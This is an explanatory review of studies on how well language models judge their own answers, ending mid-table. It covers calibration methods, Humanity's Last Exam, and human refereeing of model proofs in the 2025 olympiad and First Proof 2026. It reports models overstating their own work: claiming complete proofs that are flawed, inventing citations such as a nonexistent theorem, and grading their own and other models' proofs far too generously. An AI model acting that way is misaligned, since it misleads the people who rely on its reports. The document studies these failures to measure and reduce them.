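Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had the model answer a question at temperature 1, then showed it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Their confidence measure, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to (A) as its next token. They read this probability directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything more.

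With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to improve discrimination. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall.

Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model has trouble judging its own answers because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgement on short factual answers and arithmetic. The improvement was smaller for programs and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the model had to judge a full written solution.

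The same paper introduced P(IK), short for "I know", which is a forecast made before the model answers. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict its own success rate. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For a prediction p, the training penalty on that question is

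−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 20/30. The output therefore learns to predict average accuracy on each question.

When the largest model was both trained and tested on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. With the same trivia training, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. On GSM8K, the AUROC was only 0.624, rising to 0.752 after training on all the other tasks.

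Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own ability or just how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of about equal ability that had been trained on different text. Each model's P(IK) predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other model's, so P(IK) probably measures general difficulty to a large extent.

### Stated confidence

P(True) requires token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, also distorts these probabilities by concentrating them on the answers people prefer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked assistants to write down their confidence. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science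 set SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

In the simplest version, the model gives its best guess and a probability in one reply. Another version asks for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the guess with the highest probability. They borrowed this idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. In a third version, the model picks a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", and the researchers convert it to a number using a survey of 123 people. For comparison, they also measured agreement by sampling ten answers, keeping the most common one and using its share of the ten as the confidence.

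| Calibration error (ECE, lower is better) | Agreement among ten | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement in every row, and asking for four guesses usually improved calibration a lot. Phrases worked about as well as numbers. But the advantage of stated confidence was mostly in the scale of its values, not in how well it ranked the answers. Tian and colleagues also tested ranking by measuring how accurate the remaining answers were as the least confident ones were dropped. On this measure, agreement and stated confidence scored within about 0.02 of each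 other for both models on TriviaQA and SciQ. For Claude 1, stated confidence ranked answers clearly worse than agreement did.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which covered a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, law and ethics. The models mostly gave confidence figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence. When the prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence figure, ECE on GSM8K was 0.83 for GPT-3, 0.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Averaged over eight datasets, AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4.

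Xiong and colleagues tried four other prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step, another to judge the answer in a separate conversation, and another to give several guesses. For the last, they asked for a confidence in each step of the solution and multiplied the figures, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 overall. No prompt was best in every case, and some lowered ECE without making the model any better at judging its answers. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

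### Agreement among attempts

Agreement requires nothing but the model's answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, and seven say 42, two say 36 and one says 40. Majority voting returns 42, and the agreement is 7/10 = 0.7. Entropy measures how spread out all the answers are, not just the share of the leading one. If p_a is the share of attempts that give answer a, then

H = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

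Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten attempts agree and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differ, so a low value suggests high confidence.

Both measures depend on deciding which answers are the same. If three of the seven attempts said "forty-two" and a program treated that as a different answer, agreement would fall to 0.4 and entropy would rise to 1.28, even though the model was no less certain. A few formatting rules solve this for numbers, but not for sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy:

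1. Sample several answers to the question. Fewer than 20 were often enough.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A separate classifier with 1.5 billion parameters checks both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. On 300 hand-labelled answers, the classifier's decisions about equivalence were right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text. For OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted correctness on TriviaQA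 better than ordinary entropy or P(True) did.

The paper's formula for estimating entropy from samples is easy to misapply. It averages −ln p over the groups, which is correct only if each group is weighted by how often the model produced it. Counting "Paris" and "London" once each would give 1.20 instead of 0.33.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
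| P(IK) | The model's weights, and graded questions for training | Almost none once trained |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one call if the request comes afterwards |
| Agreement | Text only | A full attempt for each sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities in the original version | The same as agreement, plus comparisons by a small classifier |

For arithmetic, the extra attempts were worth the extra computation. Xiong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-3.5's stated confidence with agreement among five attempts raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. On professional law questions, the same change raised it only from 0.522 to 0.656. Adding more attempts, up to the 13 they tried, helped further, but by less and less.

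These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found stated confidence better calibrated than agreement. The difference probably comes from the questions. A slip in arithmetic can produce many different numbers, so wrong answers tend to differ. But a model that has learned a false fact is likely to repeat it, especially on TruthfulQA, where the questions tend to elicit particular false answers.

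The two kinds of confidence can be combined by weighting each vote by the confidence stated with it, but the evidence favours plain voting. If the model states 0.9 for each of the seven answers of 42 and 0.8 for each of the other three, the weighted share for 42 is 6.3/8.7 = 0.72, close to the unweighted 0.7. Xiong and colleagues recommend this weighting for detecting errors because it had the higher AUROC on five of six datasets with GPT-4. But on the sixth, GSM8K, it scored 0.41, worse than chance, against 0.84 for plain agreement, and the averages over all six were identical at 0.67. In 2026 Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations improved significantly on the plain majority. The weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

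### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose that 42 is wrong and the correct answer is 36. Agreement is still 0.7 and entropy is still 0.80, because neither formula uses the correct answer. If the model had answered 42 all ten times, agreement would be 1 and entropy 0, the same as for a model that always gets the problem right. Agreement can reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

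More attempts can't fix this, because they also strengthen a wrong majority. For example, a model might give the wrong answer, 42, with probability 0.7 and the correct answer, 36, with probability 0.2, independently on each attempt. Going from one attempt to eleven then raises the chance that 36 appears at least once from 20% to 91%, but it also raises the chance of an outright majority for 42 from 70% to 92%. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain that the accuracy of the vote on a whole benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. They report that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts.

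Their paper describes a separate limit on how much repeated attempts reveal about a model's average accuracy. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are easier than others. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n attempts at a problem are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, even a thousand attempts are worth fewer than ten. For the model in the previous section that always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest, ρ is 1, so a second attempt at each problem adds nothing to the estimate. Testing new problems would. This limit doesn't make repeated attempts useless for studying consistency, since they are the only way to find out that ρ is 1.

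*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often choosing a different answer from among the attempts could have corrected a wrong majority vote. Three models gave 16 answers to each of 150 questions. The majority answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was correct in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the attempts only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have helped in the other 57%.

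High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because wrong attempts can concentrate on the same answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows how the agreement needed depends on how widely the wrong attempts are spread. If they are spread evenly over at least two answers, no wrong answer can have more than half of all the attempts, so any answer with more than half must be right. With three wrong answers, the threshold falls to a third. But when the most common answer in the paper's data was wrong, the wrong attempts were typically as concentrated as if they were spread over only 1.33 to 1.50 answers, depending on the model, which raises the threshold to between 67% and 75%. A user can't calculate the threshold for a new problem, because it depends on which answers are wrong.

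Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who sampled 15 answers per question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the errors that never varied. This is expected, since those errors have zero entropy by definition while some correct answers vary.

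Asking a different company's model only partly solves the problem. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as chance would predict given each model's preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key.

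Agreement still carries some information. In all twelve of Ding's main comparisons, questions with higher agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, though the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement can also save money. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the attempts had reached a consensus reduced the average number of attempts from 50 to about 20 with no loss of accuracy. Deciding when to trust the vote is harder. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested this on two small models, for which voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of GPQA Diamond problems. Using agreement to decide which problems to put to a vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with always taking 64 attempts.

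### The methods compared in 2026

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) compared the methods on two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. A second call showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was true. The researchers call this P(True) as well, but here the model writes the figure, whereas Kadavath and colleagues read it from the token probabilities. Three more calls asked the question again, and agreement was the share of these answers that matched the original. The researchers dropped one question with a disputed answer.

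| Confidence signal | Extra calls | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Sonnet 5 | ECE, DeepSeek Flash | ECE, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0 | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| P(True), in a second call | 1 | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more attempts | 3 | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 3 | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

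Stated confidence, the cheapest method, did very well, with an AUROC far above any that Xiong and colleagues found for it in 2023. However, the method is well suited to trivia, as the results of Tian and colleagues had already suggested, and the study is small. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and Sonnet 5 made eight, so a single error can move the AUROC by several points. The differences between stated confidence and P(True) are too small to rank them, and averaging stated confidence with agreement did not reliably help.

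Agreement did badly partly because the models repeated their errors. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer. Even with unanimous support for every correct answer, those four ties would have limited the AUROC to (5 + 4/2)/9 = 0.78, so the measured 0.765 is close to the maximum. Only two of Sonnet 5's eight errors had unanimous support, which would have allowed an AUROC of up to 0.875. Its lower score may be partly due to the matching rule, which compared the text of answers and not their meaning. When the researchers checked the same rule's grading by hand, they found that it had rejected seven correct answers across the two models, such as "Hazell" in place of "James Hazell". Grouping answers by meaning, or taking more than three extra attempts, might have raised agreement's score.

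On harder questions, the ranking of the methods is less clear. Ding compared them on 50 GPQA Diamond questions with GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On 50 AIME problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure only three times, and those figures were nearly the same.

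The wording of the request also affects the confidence figure. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, once as a probability of being correct from 0 to 100, and once as a probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The figures differed from those given by the original P(True) request by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that sent answers below 0.8 to a person for checking would have treated them differently. With the reworded request, AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek Flash but fell from 0.959 to 0.927 for Sonnet 5. Some of the change for Sonnet 5 may be ordinary variation between attempts, since its temperature can't be set to zero. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature zero and still had the largest average change, so wording probably explains most of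 its shift. Anyone who chooses a confidence threshold from test results should therefore use it with the same prompt.

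## From 2025: claims and confidence on hard mathematics

On hard mathematics, a model can overstate what it has achieved by stating high confidence in a wrong final answer, presenting a flawed proof as complete, or grading its own work too highly. Researchers have measured these problems with different methods and mostly on different models, so a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

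### Confidence in final answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions and measured models' confidence in their final answers. The questions cover over a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote them, and each question has a short answer that is easy to check. Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% in one reply. Another model, o3-mini, then judges whether the answer is correct and copies out the confidence. If the reply gives no confidence, o3-mini must enter 100%, so a model that often left it out would look more overconfident than it was.

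The benchmark's calibration error is a root mean square. It groups answers by confidence, as ECE does, but squares the gaps before averaging them:

calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² ).

For two equally large groups with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 between confidence and accuracy, the root-mean-square calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.158, compared with an ECE of 0.15. Neither measures discrimination. Phan and colleagues call confident wrong answers a sign of hallucination, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could invent every answer and still have no calibration error if it always stated 0% confidence.

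These are the launch results on the questions without images:

| Model | Used to select the questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 87 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8 | 84 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4 | 80 |

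The two columns of results also put bounds on each model's mean confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root mean square gap. If no group of answers was underconfident, the average gap also can't be smaller than the square of the root mean square gap, because every gap is at most 1. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average gap was between 0.77 and 0.88, so its mean confidence was between about 80% and 90% on questions that it almost always got wrong. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives a mean confidence between 62% and 82%.

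None of these calibration figures is for mathematics alone. Phan and colleagues report accuracy by subject, and on the text-only mathematics questions o3-mini got 18.6% right and GPT-4o 2.3%. They report calibration error only for the whole benchmark and for its text-only part.

### Questions kept because models failed them

The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions makes the launch figures hard to interpret. Contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 such attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

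Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers accuracy by design. It also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, even for a model that isn't overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, states 70% confidence each time and gets 700 right. Someone then builds a benchmark from the 300 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, its accuracy on the benchmark is 0 and its calibration error is 70%. If it instead has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, it will get about 210 of the 300 right the second time, and the gap will almost disappear. So the size of the effect depends on how consistently the model repeats its errors. The models in the table repeated most of theirs. For example, o1 had already failed nearly all the exact-answer questions during selection, and it got only 7.8% of the text-only questions right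 when Phan and colleagues tested it again.

Selection exaggerates a model's overconfidence less when the model has good discrimination. Suppose a model states 0.9 on 500 questions and gets 450 right, and states 0.1 on another 500 and gets 50 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its mean confidence on the questions it failed is only 0.18, because it had stated 0.1 on most of them. A model like this wouldn't show GPT-4o's mean confidence of 80% or more on its failures. Either GPT-4o was overconfident before selection, or its confidence did little to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and the launch figures don't show which.

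Four of the eight models in the table were not used to select the questions. Their calibration errors average 81%, compared with 86% for the four that were, so the large errors aren't limited to models tested on their own failures. But the selection probably affected all eight, since different models tend to fail the same questions. The benchmark also has no easy questions, so it can't be used to test whether the same models are underconfident on those, as the hard–easy effect would predict. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids selecting for failure by testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' open conjectures.

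### Wrong answer keys and newer models

Selecting questions that models fail also lets in questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues themselves estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions or answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. They then tested newer models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts at each question.

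| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Calibration error, original (%) | Accuracy, corrected (%) | Calibration error, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 73 | 29.0 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 56 | 36.4 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 66 | 38.2 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 55 | 38.8 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 45 | 43.3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 40 | 46.8 | 32 |
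| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 48.2 | 49 |

The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Many of its apparent confident errors must have been correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key. The true size of this effect is uncertain because Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models as evidence when they checked and repaired questions. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrected key may still be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

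Even with the corrections, every model in the table has a calibration error of at least 32%. The errors are much lower than at launch, partly because the newer models get more questions right. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on the original questions rose by 34 points and calibration error fell by 26, so Gemini's stated confidence may not have fallen. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by 35 points and calibration error fell by 43, which suggests that Claude's confidence fell somewhat.

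The newest model in this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026, so the figures don't cover the stronger models released since. Zhai and colleagues' comparison by subject again measures only accuracy, so the size of the gap in mathematics is still unknown.

### Proofs from the 2025 US olympiad

Problems that ask for a proof usually have no final answer to check against a key, so someone has to read the whole argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had people grade models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest with six problems worth seven points each. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training. Eleven reasoning models made four attempts at each problem, producing 264 proofs. Two graders marked each proof independently. All the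 graders had been members of a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stage of selection for one.

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three could in principle have been trained on the solutions.

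The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at the second problem, in which it conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution. They say that human contestants, by contrast, usually know whether they have solved a problem, but this comparison rests on the researchers' experience of competitions, not on a test. The prompt may also have discouraged the models from admitting failure. It asked for a thorough answer with every step of the proof and warned that skipping steps would lower the grade, but did not mention that a model could say it was stuck.

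In the failed proofs, models often glossed over the difficult part of the argument. They called crucial steps trivial, as o3-mini did especially often, or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general. In all four of its attempts at the sixth problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find. Comparing a model's attempts would often not have revealed the errors, because the model tended to try the same wrong strategy every time.

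These results are now out of date as a measure of ability. By June 2026, newer models were producing acceptable proofs of some research-level statements in the First Proof test, described below. That test also provides newer evidence on whether models admit that a proof has failed.

### Models as graders of their own proofs

Petrov and colleagues also had three of the models grade all the proofs, including their own. Each grader received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table gives average totals out of 42.

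| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
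| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

All three models graded their own proofs far too generously. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. The corresponding scores were 1.5 and 18.4 for Claude 3.7, and 8.0 and 15.9 for o4-mini.

The graders gave high marks to bad proofs in general, and favouritism towards their own work isn't the main reason for the inflated grades, because each was even more generous to some other model. For example, o3-mini added 18.6 points to its own total but 22.6 to QwQ's, and Claude 3.7 added 16.9 to its own but 19.8 to o1-pro's. Grades from o4-mini do show some sign of favouritism towards models from its own company, OpenAI. They exceeded the experts' grades by an average of 8.5 points for OpenAI's four models and 2.8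 points for the other seven.

The grades from o3-mini also did almost nothing to distinguish better work from worse. It gave its highest total to QwQ, which the experts scored among the lowest, and ranked the experts' top model below eight others. Subtracting a constant from its grades would not fix the ranking. For most models not made by OpenAI, o4-mini's grades were much closer to the experts'.

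A model checking its own proof of a new result has no marking scheme or correct solution to consult, so its task would probably be harder than this one. However, these figures are for graders from the first half of 2025, and First Proof did not ask its newer systems for grades.

### First Proof, 2026

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on statements they have proved but not yet published. The first batch, described in *First Proof* (2026), had ten questions, which anyone could try for a week in February. The organisers did not regard it as a benchmark, partly because ten questions are too few, and they did not grade the submissions or check how participants had produced them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, after feedback from experts, thought at least five of its models' proofs were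 likely to be correct. According to an article quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, some participants' submissions appeared to come from long dialogues with mathematicians. The first batch therefore can't show how often a system working alone wrongly claims to have a proof.

The second batch is much better evidence. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were university-built programs that call public models many times and check the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and Moonshot, from UCLA, were both based mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus was based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two or three specialists refereed each anonymous submission as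 they would a journal article, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

In the next table, the first two verdicts count as acceptable. The last column shows how many failed submissions, according to the published summaries of the referees' reports, included an admission that the proof was incomplete.

| System | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Failures that admitted being incomplete |
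|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| All four | 17 | 22 | 5 |

ProofCouncil has only nine submissions because server errors prevented it from answering one problem. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. For comparison, the best model on the high-school olympiad a year earlier earned 30% of the points.

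Only five of the 22 failed submissions clearly admitted a gap, and one of those then continued as if the proof were complete. In a sixth, a referee thought the system had noticed its mistake. The summaries describe three others as complete proofs in their own terms. For the remaining 13, the summaries mostly don't record what the submission claimed, so more may have admitted a gap.

On two problems, systems built on the same underlying model differed in whether they acknowledged that their proofs were incomplete. The fourth problem concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system solved it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, from which the rest of the proof followed trivially. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made some progress on the same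 problem and said that it had not proved the main result. On the fifth problem, about a random process, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result that holds almost everywhere as one that holds everywhere. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. UCLA's system listed conditions that would have been sufficient for a proof and acknowledged that it had not established them.

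Instructions probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT's prompt, which included an instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". The university programs also used far more computing time for checking and revising. On the fourth problem, ProofCouncil's calls cost $951 and ChatGPT's cost $10. These two problems are good evidence that a system built on a 2026 model can admit failure, but they don't show that it will do so reliably. ProofCouncil and UCLA's system had six other failures between them, and there is no mention of an admission in the summaries of those.

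Momus's three admissions are weaker evidence. Its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls and that the program controlling the run had inserted disclaimers into some outputs. At least some of the admissions may therefore come from error handling rather than the model's judgement of its proof.

The referees' complaints closely resemble those from the 2025 olympiad. The models proved routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them standard arguments. The referees found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 submissions. Models from the first half of 2026 thus still show these flaws, although they can solve much harder problems.

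As with Humanity's Last Exam, the way the problems were selected makes failure more common than it would be on ordinary work. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which solved none of the ten in the final set. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures in ten therefore do not show how often it is wrong about mathematics in general.

### Proofs that a program can check

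In a formal proof language such as Lean or Isabelle, the statement and every step of its proof are written as code. A checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers then have to trust the checker and its basic assumptions but not the model, so an accepted proof is equally reliable whether the model stated 30% or 99% confidence in it.

Such a check would have caught several of the failures in First Proof. Two of Momus's submissions were attempted proofs of false statements, which a sound checker can't accept. ChatGPT's invented theorem would have had to appear either in the library of proved results or as an extra assumption, and a checker can list every assumption a proof uses. A step that needed a result to hold everywhere would have failed if the library contained only the almost-everywhere version.

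The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what the person intended. For example, 400 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Someone counting them might formalise the condition as "not divisible by both 2 and 5". This excludes only the multiples of 10, so the answer becomes 900, and a checker would accept a correct proof of it. The same can happen in research. On First Proof's fourth problem, UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem than the one it had been given. A formal version of that proof could have passed every check except a comparison with the original problem.

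*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) makes this comparison a separate step. It uses First Proof's referee reports to test automatic graders, and before judging a proof, a model has to decide whether the theorem proved is the assigned one. The model can get this wrong too, but it has much less to judge than a whole proof. A mathematician can also make the comparison, since reading one formal statement takes far less time than refereeing a proof, which can be up to 12 pages long in First Proof. If the person who poses the problem writes the formal statement, the model cannot change it.

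Petrov and colleagues objected in 2025 that formal languages make poor use of models' skill with ordinary language, and that a small error can cause a checker to reject an otherwise valid proof. Both are good reasons not to measure mathematical ability by formal proofs alone. The second problem matters much less to someone who wants to rely on a result, because the model can correct the error and try again. But a rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, or even that the informal argument behind it is wrong. When a model can't produce a proof that the checker accepts, the user has to rely on an expert or on the model's stated confidence.

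## From 2025: forecasting one's own score before and after a test

A model that forecasts its success before an attempt has no answer to inspect, so it must judge how hard the task is and how good it is at tasks of that kind. It may judge one better than the other. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to forecast whether they would answer questions correctly. The forecasts ranked questions fairly well by the chance of success, but seemed to reflect general difficulty more than the particular model's ability. Forecasts are most useful when an attempt is expensive or a failure does damage, because someone can decide beforehand not to let the model try.

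*Looking Inward* (2024) offers one reason why forecasting might be hard. When its models predicted properties of their own responses, they did no better on some properties than always guessing the most common behaviour, and these tended to be properties of long responses. Most problems worth forecasting have long solutions, and if a model predicts its behaviour by simulating the response internally, a long response probably won't fit into the computation that produces a single token.

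### People and chatbots on the same tests

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies at Carnegie Mellon University. In three of them, participants estimated their total score before and after a test. One test was a drawing game like Pictionary, with 20 quick sketches to identify. Another had 22 two-option trivia questions about details that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last had 30 two-option questions about an unnamed university, using data that wasn't online. Everyone did a short practice round with feedback before forecasting their score. Each model played the drawing game 30 times or took a trivia test 100 times, and the table gives averages.

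| Test | Participant | Forecast before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
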